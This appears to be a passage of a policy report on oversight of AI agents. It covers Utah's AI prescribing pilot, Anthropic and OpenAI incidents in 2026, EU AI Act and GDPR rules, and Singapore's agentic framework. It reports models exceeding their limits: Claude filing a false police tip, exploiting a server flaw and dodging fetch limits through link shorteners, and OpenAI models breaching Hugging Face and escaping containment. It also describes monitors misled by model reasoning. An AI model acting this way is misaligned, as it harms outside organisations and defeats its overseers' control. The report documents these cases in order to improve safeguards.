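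The state has responded to some of these concerns. It set up a working group with the board, and board members helped develop the Nolla pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to consult a patient's health record. The state's slides list better use of records among the changes to the pilot. A record could reveal a diagnosis or test result that the patient forgot to mention, but it would not show the patient's current blood pressure.

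The state and the companies argue mainly that AI prescribing improves access to care. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. Medical Economics (2026) cites Doctronic's figure that new patients in major US cities wait about 26 days for an appointment. The company argues that people who cannot renew a prescription in time go without their medicine. Fadul makes a related argument for Nolla, that dermatologists who spend less time on simple acne can spend more on skin cancer.

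Doctronic also argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects and other medicines could be safer than current practice even though it makes mistakes. The pilot does not directly test this, because it compares the AI's decisions with those of physicians who review the AI's questions and answers. A stronger test would randomly assign patients to the AI or to their usual clinic and compare how many had harmful drug interactions or ran out of medicine.

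Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting them. Those figures are a reason to try faster renewals, but they do not show how many deaths an AI could prevent. Doctronic's benchmarks include patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, but not whether patients then take the medicine.

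## Detecting and stopping unintended actions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI run their own models through far too many tests and internal tasks for people to approve each action, so both companies depend on software to detect and stop unwanted actions. In 2026, both found that their models had acted on other organisations' systems in ways nobody had intended.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases from evaluations, which are tests of a model, and from employees' own use of Claude. Anthropic sorted them into four kinds:

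- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It presented the cases as examples of what it had identified so far, so they are not a full count.

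Claude was doing ordinary work at the time, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it encountered a mismatched credential.

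Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures work. It is also changing Claude's training. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer tasks might have prevented some of the failures. Yang and colleagues similarly found that agents and their checkers do better when someone states the scope. But users give Claude vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers.

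Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) asked outside testers to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The second would then be false, and may lead the model to conclude that the internet it can see is part of the test.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

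On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects information from the public. Claude filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the records of their unsolved murder website. It had been marked as spam and had never reached them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip.

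Anthropic had delegated the choice of task as well as the work. Because the pages were random, it seems no person had considered whether a police tip site was suitable for a test. Software that let Claude read pages but blocked it from submitting forms would have prevented the tip. It would also have helped in another case the Associated Press mentions, in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first.

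Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times (October 2026). The delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months. The police also complained that Anthropic had taken months to inform them, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026).

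These views are compatible, because Anthropic was describing the outcome and the police were objecting to the delay. But the outcome was mild because the tip was marked as spam on a website Anthropic did not control. If it had reached a detective in July, the police could have spent weeks investigating it before anyone told them it was false.

### From the action to the notice

The time between an unintended action and a warning to the people affected has four parts:

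| Interval | What ends it | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Action to detection | A person or a monitor notices the action | Checking actions as they happen |
| Detection to decision | A person or an automatic rule decides to stop the system | Clear authority, or a rule that needs no person |
| Decision to halt | The system can produce no further actions | A stop mechanism that people have tested |
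| Halt to notice | The organisation tells those affected | Logs that identify them, and someone responsible for telling them |

A faster halt would have made no difference in Philadelphia, because Claude needed to submit only one form and had presumably finished its task long before anyone at Anthropic saw what it had done. The delay came from finding the tip and reporting it. The Associated Press does not say when Anthropic found the tip, so it is unclear from the story whether finding it or reporting it took longer.

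OpenAI says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. This figure covers only the interval from decision to halt. An invented example shows how much that interval can matter. Suppose an agent submits six unwanted forms a minute. A monitor notices after 40 minutes, a person takes 15 minutes to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds, or 0.58 minutes:

6 × (40 + 15 + 0.58) ≈ 333 forms

An instant halt would prevent only three or four of the form submissions. If the monitor instead detects the problem within 10 seconds and triggers the halt automatically, the agent submits four or five forms in total, and the halt takes up 35 of the 45 seconds. A faster halt is therefore most useful once detection and the decision to halt are both automatic.

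### How Anthropic searches for unintended actions

Anthropic's earlier incidents show that detection can take a long time. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be offline, but a faulty setup left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did.

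That scan missed some transcripts. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that it had found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

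Anthropic's August post helps explain the delays. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss something that happens only once, as it can in Utah's later stages of review.

In August, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the action never reaches another system, nobody has to make a quick decision. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training, but modified it to avoid teaching the model to evade monitoring.

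This classifier might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip. Claude's task involved real web pages, so internet access was presumably expected, and submitting a form is not an attempt to break out. A monitor can catch such an action only if it has information about what the task permits, which Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors.

A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents from July. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three. But monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported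 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that overseeing frontier models is getting harder in general.

Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more precise.

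### OpenAI's Control Room

In a more serious incident in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target the platform, and the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

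On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch failed, and Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (2026) reported that an alert did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

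The company has since introduced a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
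3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, while 凤凰网 counts them from the moment Control Room receives the order. These moments are almost the same when a monitor stops a job automatically. A person who decides to stop a job still has to find the right one and send the order, which could take a confused employee much longer than 35 seconds. Knight's technicians spent 45 minutes looking for a fault while the losses grew.

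If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. A model therefore cannot keep running by disabling the system that would stop it. The disadvantage is that one fault can interrupt a great deal of research, though such interruptions are easier to accept in a laboratory than in a benefits office.

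Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for withdrawing a model, so the 35-second figure does not apply to agents that customers run.

Even within research, 35 seconds is long enough for a lot of harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Only a block before the action can prevent harm that fast, because a halt would come too late to stop anything but the next action.

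### Why a halt does not undo earlier actions

Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but a program that an agent has already started may not need that output to keep running. Someone may then have to stop the program separately, as with the furniture maker's payment software.

Actions on another organisation's systems are harder still to reverse. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on a public software registry, and 15 systems installed it. Halting the model then would not have removed the package from any of them. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 copied a real company's user data and deleted some of its records. Halting the model would not have deleted the copies or restored the records. Kill functions in trading cannot reverse completed trades either.

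The organisation that received the action may be able to repair the damage by deleting a false tip, removing a package, changing exposed passwords or restoring records from a backup. But it has to know what happened, and it may not be able to work that out alone. A false tip from Claude would have looked to the Philadelphia police like one from a person, and only Anthropic's records could show where it came from.

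### Telling the organisations affected

Reporting an incident quickly can make the report less accurate. Anthropic first described the July incidents as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Six weeks later, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

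To protect itself, an organisation needs to know what a model did, when, and which accounts or records were involved. It does not need to know why the model acted, so an AI company can send those facts as soon as it has confirmed them and explain the model's behaviour later. Philadelphia's police could have checked their records in July if they had received a two-sentence notice with a date.

Telling the affected organisation is also separate from telling the public. Anthropic notified the police two days before it published its report, and did not name other organisations in the report. Publication lets other companies learn from an incident, but can expose a weakness the victim has not yet fixed.

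OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. A commitment to notify others would be easier to check if it had a time limit, as the halt does. The limit could run from detection, since a company cannot report an incident it has not found. It would not cover the time before detection, so the company would also have to publish how long its incidents had gone unnoticed.

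### Offline training and reviews before wider use

Keeping a model away from outside systems prevents harm that stopping the model or giving notice cannot repair. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the change on 23 October. By then, OpenAI had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models under tighter security, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

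OpenAI's November post sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. During research, monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. OpenAI's strongest models also continually test the containment to find gaps before another model uses them. A model must pass a review before staff can use it, and another before public release.

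Like Utah's stages, these reviews tie wider use to evidence from narrower use. But the company sets this requirement itself, whereas in Utah companies need the state's approval. The reviews also come too late to prevent an incident like the one in September, which happened during training. At that stage, protection depends on the containment, the monitors and the halt.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each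 new level of AI capability brings complexity that is difficult to predict.

In a safety case for a halt system, the company would have to show that a warning leads to a stop, not just list controls as Knight's compliance staff did. It could test this by running a harmless job that takes a forbidden action at a known time, then measuring how long each step takes: detecting the action, deciding to stop the job and halting it. Such a drill might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's kill switch before September.

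It is harder to obtain evidence about a model's behaviour offline. Anthropic recreated parts of its July incidents in a simulation. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

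A model trained and tested offline may first encounter live websites when employees begin to use it. Reviewers have to rely largely on simulations before then, so close monitoring matters most in the first weeks of staff use, when a form submitted or a command run by mistake can again reach someone outside the company.

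## What EU law requires of human oversight

Two EU laws set rules for human oversight of automated actions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts when software can make significant decisions about people on its own, whether or not it uses AI. Both laws focus on harm to people more than on harm to a company's money or data, so many of the agents described so far fall outside their oversight rules.

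### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU safety law requires an outside check on that product. Other AI systems are high-risk if their intended purpose appears in Annex III of the AI Act, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits and policing.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how to apply this test but are not binding. According to the draft, adding human involvement does not change whether a use is on the list, so a provider cannot avoid the rules just by adding an approval step.

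A system on the list can still be exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

Two invented agents show how the test works:

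| | Agent that screens job applicants | Agent that reorders office supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An application arrives | Paper stock falls below ten boxes |
| Triggered action | The agent scores the applicant and emails an invitation or a rejection | The agent orders from the cheapest supplier and pays |
| Part of a regulated product? | No | No |
| Use listed in Annex III? | Yes, recruitment | No |
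| Exempt? | No, because it profiles applicants | Does not need an exemption |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The screening agent would still be high-risk if it only ranked applicants and a recruiter made every decision. In a similar example from the guidelines, recruiters can override a tool's "top 5 candidates" but rely on its rankings as a main source of information. An agent that only converted CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt, unless it was part of a larger system that evaluated the applicants.

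The high-risk rules don't cover the supplies agent, however much it can spend without approval. But they might if it also ranked self-employed cleaners by their past reviews. The guidelines treat a platform that ranks self-employed service providers as high-risk, because the ranking affects their access to work. A tool that compares offers is not high-risk unless it in effect selects or excludes the self-employed person behind an offer, so the agent could still compare paper prices.

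Whether a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk depends largely on how the provider describes it. If the provider markets the agent for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking applicants.

### Who falls outside

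The furniture maker's inbox agent would not be high-risk, and neither would the agents that deleted PocketOS's database or sorted Cline's bug reports. Nannini and colleagues classify an accounting agent that triggers payments as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

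The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Older automation may fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Knight's order router and Michigan's logic trees would probably not qualify as AI systems. If Michigan's system had used AI, it would have fallen under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers decisions about public benefits. An AI system that prescribes medicine would probably be high-risk through the rules on medical devices.

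A company that uses an AI system outside the high-risk category still has to take measures to help its staff understand AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, weakened this duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they have to help staff develop that understanding without guaranteeing any particular level. The supplies agent's owner must help staff learn about AI, but the Act does not require the owner to give any of them a way to stop the agent.

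### Article 14, point by point

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's main rule on oversight. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

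Overseers need to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it so that they notice when it behaves unexpectedly. A recruiter overseeing the screening agent might need to know that it misreads CVs with two columns. The recruiter also needs a way to see if the agent's rejection rate jumps from 80% to 95% overnight.

The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to **remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when it gives them information or recommendations for a decision. But awareness may not change what they do. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though they knew that someone was evaluating them. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual, but planting a few wrong scores and counting how many the recruiters catch would be a better test of whether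 the oversight works.

**Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly.** A score of 62 out of 100 means little to a recruiter who does not know what the agent measured or how other applicants scored. The Act mentions interpretation tools and methods but does not say how detailed an explanation must be.

The overseer must also be free to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the screening agent emails rejections at once, the recruiter cannot disregard a score before it takes effect. Holding the emails for a day would give the recruiter time to do so.

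The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to intervene in it or stop it, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If an agent has already passed 300 rejection emails to a company's email server, stopping the agent may not stop the emails. The provider has to work out in advance what a safe state is, and the answer may depend on software that the deployer chose.

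Article 14 requires human approval before action only when AI identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work.

### Staff, logs and monitoring

Deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requires more than having someone's name beside each decision, as Michigan's agency did in many cases. The Act does not limit how many cases one person may review or specify how long each review should take, though "support" could reasonably include enough time.

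Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. They must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. An applicant would therefore know that the screening agent was used, but not necessarily why it gave them a low score.

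High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the rule on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use and after sale. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for a case like Patti Jo Cahoo's in Michigan, where a year passed between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. A benefits agency could hardly justify keeping logs for only six months if people regularly learn of its decisions after that.

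Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from. Suppose the screening agent keeps learning from the company's hiring records. If it gives low scores to applicants with career breaks, recruiters hire fewer of them, and the next round of data seems to confirm that such people are unsuitable. A recruiter who reviews applications individually is unlikely to notice the loop, because each low score is consistent with the company's past decisions.

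The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider, after it sells the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The article does not mention interactions with ordinary software, such as the furniture maker's payment program, but the provider may need to examine those too to judge whether its system still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

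### When a change requires a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider described in advance in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

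This rule could apply to a deployer that adds a trigger. Suppose the provider designed the screening agent to rank applicants, with instructions for a recruiter to review the ranking and send the emails. The employer then connects the ranking directly to its email system, which rejects everyone below a certain score. The agent's scores don't change, but the recruiter can no longer override them before the emails go out. If the provider had not planned for this connection, it is probably a substantial modification.

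The employer would then take on the provider's duties for its modified version. Under the amended Act, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known limitations and give the technical access needed for testing. A provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, but the maker of a screening agent could not use this exception because the agent was high-risk from the start.

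Agents are harder to assess than most software because their behaviour can change without a new release, for example when they store memories or adapt to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would also help deployers notice when a new connection changes what the agent can do.

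The new assessment might not involve anyone outside the company. According to the July regulation, outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one area of Annex III, biometrics, so the provider of a screening agent would assess its own system.

### The postponed dates

The oversight rules do not apply yet. The original Act set a date of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The July regulation postponed it, and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its official text gives these dates:

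| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The postponed rules include those on classification, logging, oversight and deployers' duties. The monitoring rule in Article 72 is in another chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it should have no practical effect before the classification rules apply.

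Many systems already on sale will remain exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules will cover a system released before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The May draft of the guidelines gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the final regulation moved it to the new dates. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of its screening agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. An agent may soon lose the exemption if its provider regularly replaces its model or adds tools, because one of those changes could count as significant.

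### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and it covers automated systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

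Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change whether a use is on the AI Act's list. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a token gesture is not enough. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

Suppose that 600 people apply for a job and the screening agent recommends rejecting 570. If the agent sends the rejections itself, nobody has taken part in those decisions. If a recruiter spends ten minutes approving the list, each applicant gets about one second:

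600 seconds ÷ 570 ≈ 1.05 seconds

The recruiter could not have read the applications in that time, because spending two minutes on each would take 19 hours. The employer would therefore struggle to show that a person made the decisions. The employer might instead have the recruiter read the 60 applications closest to the cut-off, but the other 510 rejections would still be automated.

The employer could argue that automation was necessary to enter into a contract with the successful applicant. According to the authorities' guidance, this may be true when a company receives tens of thousands of applications. The argument is much weaker with 600.

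### When a score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Article 22 covers a company that only supplies a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

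The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the person could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but the rules on automated decisions would not require it to explain the score.

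The judgment matters for triggered actions because the court considered the practical effect of an earlier step. An organisation cannot assume that an automated score is only advice just because another company, or an employee, formally acts on it. But the court did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score for it to count as more than advice. A score that settles nearly every case clearly does, but one that recruiters overrule in a third of cases might not. The answer could depend on whether they overrule it for the applicants with the lowest scores.

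### The British test and the proposed EU change

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can define by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of cases.

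The phrase resembles the European guidance, and the one-second review would probably fail both tests. In the EU, the rejections must then fall under one of the three exceptions. But in Britain, the employer can generally automate them without those exceptions, as long as it does not use sensitive data and has another lawful basis for processing the applicants' data. It must still tell applicants about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

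The British approach therefore relies more on review after the system has acted. Such a review helps an applicant who complains while the job is still open, but it does little for someone who never asks for one. Michigan's experience shows that many people may not contest a decision even when they stand to lose thousands of dollars. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU.

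The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 in a separate bill, published alongside the AI Act amendments in November 2025. The bill would present the rule as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would make it easier for the employer with 600 applicants to justify automatic rejections.

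The July 2026 regulation amended the AI Act and laws on aviation and machinery, but it did not make this change. It confirms that the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected. The original wording of Article 22 remains in force unless the European Parliament and member states agree to the separate proposal.

### Irreversible and very fast actions

Outside remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not say when a person must approve an action in advance. However, Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to reduce a high-risk system's risks until the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable. This supports an argument for requiring approval before some irreversible actions, because reviewing them afterwards cannot reduce the harm they have done. If the residual risk of even one such action is unacceptable, the provider needs a control that works before the action takes place.

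Sorting emergency calls, which is on the Annex III list, is a good example. If an agent wrongly gives a call about a heart attack low priority, an audit the next morning is too late to help the caller. Requiring a dispatcher to approve every priority could delay ambulances for everyone. A hard limit might work better, where the agent could raise a call's priority by itself but only a dispatcher could lower it.

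The argument has limits. The Act includes a rule for advance confirmation in one area, which suggests that legislators did not intend to require it everywhere. In most Annex III cases, the provider also decides whether the residual risk is acceptable and has a commercial reason to decide that it is. The argument is strongest when a single error could cause serious harm and the provider cannot show that such errors are extremely rare.

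A stop button cannot replace advance control if the action is too fast. If the employer's email system sends 20 rejections a second, all 570 go out in less than half a minute. A recruiter who notices a problem after a minute would be too late to stop any of them, and even OpenAI's 35-second halt would be too slow.

Rolling the system back may also fail. The recruiter can restore an applicant's status in the database and send an apology, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that mostly operate without people. Nannini and colleagues add that agents trained by reinforcement learning may learn to evade oversight, and they favour enforcing permission limits outside the model.

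Despite these objections, Article 14 can still be useful for fast agents, because it requires oversight that is effective and suited to the system's autonomy. A provider that offered only a stop button for an agent that finishes in 30 seconds would have difficulty meeting that standard. It would have a stronger case if it added a delay, limited the number of actions or required approval.

### A chain without an obvious decision

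Suppose that a cleaning company employs 300 people on variable shifts and uses several programs to manage them:

1. A customer emails a complaint. An AI model labels it "late arrival" and adds it to the cleaner's record.
2. A third such label within 30 days triggers a rule that moves the cleaner from the regular list to the reserve list.
3. The scheduling software offers new shifts to the regular list first, and few are left for the reserve list.
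4. After 60 days without a shift, the payroll software closes the cleaner's account.

The cleaner has in effect lost the job, but nobody decided to dismiss them. The model sorted an email, and the other programs updated a list, filled shifts and closed an inactive account.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the chain is probably high-risk, although the three steps other than the model's follow fixed rules. The Commission would assess linked components together if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and Annex III of the AI Act lists both evaluating workers and ending their employment. Taken alone, the model's work looks exempt from the high-risk rules, because the Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task.

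The difficulty lies in the word "intended". The provider may have sold the model only to sort customers' emails, and the company may have connected it to staff records later. The company would then probably have changed the model's intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties, perhaps without knowing it. The person who set up the list rule may not have known that an AI model produced the labels, and the provider cannot see what the company does with the labels.

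Whether the GDPR applies does not depend on what the provider intended or on whether the software is AI. Losing most of one's shifts is a significant effect, and no person was involved. The rule in step 2 is the clearest candidate for an automated decision, because it largely determines what happens afterwards. The SCHUFA judgment supports this, since it prevents an organisation from treating an influential early step as mere preparation. The company would find it hard to argue that moving people to the reserve list without anyone looking at their cases is necessary for their contracts.

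But the cleaner has to find out what happened, and all they see is that their shifts have stopped. If the chain is high-risk, from December 2027 the company will have to tell its staff about the system, but a general notice may not lead anyone to connect a customer's complaint with the lost shifts. If the company keeps the model's logs for exactly six months, the log of the first complaint could also be gone about three months after the account closes.

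A separate EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital labour platform. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive would not cover the cleaning company if the company is an ordinary employer, but the rule avoids the dispute over intended purpose because it depends on what happens to the worker.

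Even then, the company would need to put the person at the right step. A manager asked to approve the closure in step 4 would see, correctly, that the cleaner had not worked for 60 days, and would probably approve it. At step 2, the manager could read the three complaints, ask the cleaner about them, and perhaps learn that all three came from one customer whose building opens late.

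## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy AI agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published guidance for organisations that use AI agents they have built or bought. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the guidance creates no legal duties. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes it as a best-practice guide. IMDA issued a new version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

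IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. An organisation should limit the risk before it deploys an agent, make people accountable for what the agent does, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train the people who use it.

### Limiting the risk in advance

Organisations first decide whether to use an agent, because ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better. IMDA then asks them to consider how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Errors are more likely when the task is complex, or the agent has a lot of freedom or reads material from outside. The harm depends on factors such as the data the agent can see, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the changes.

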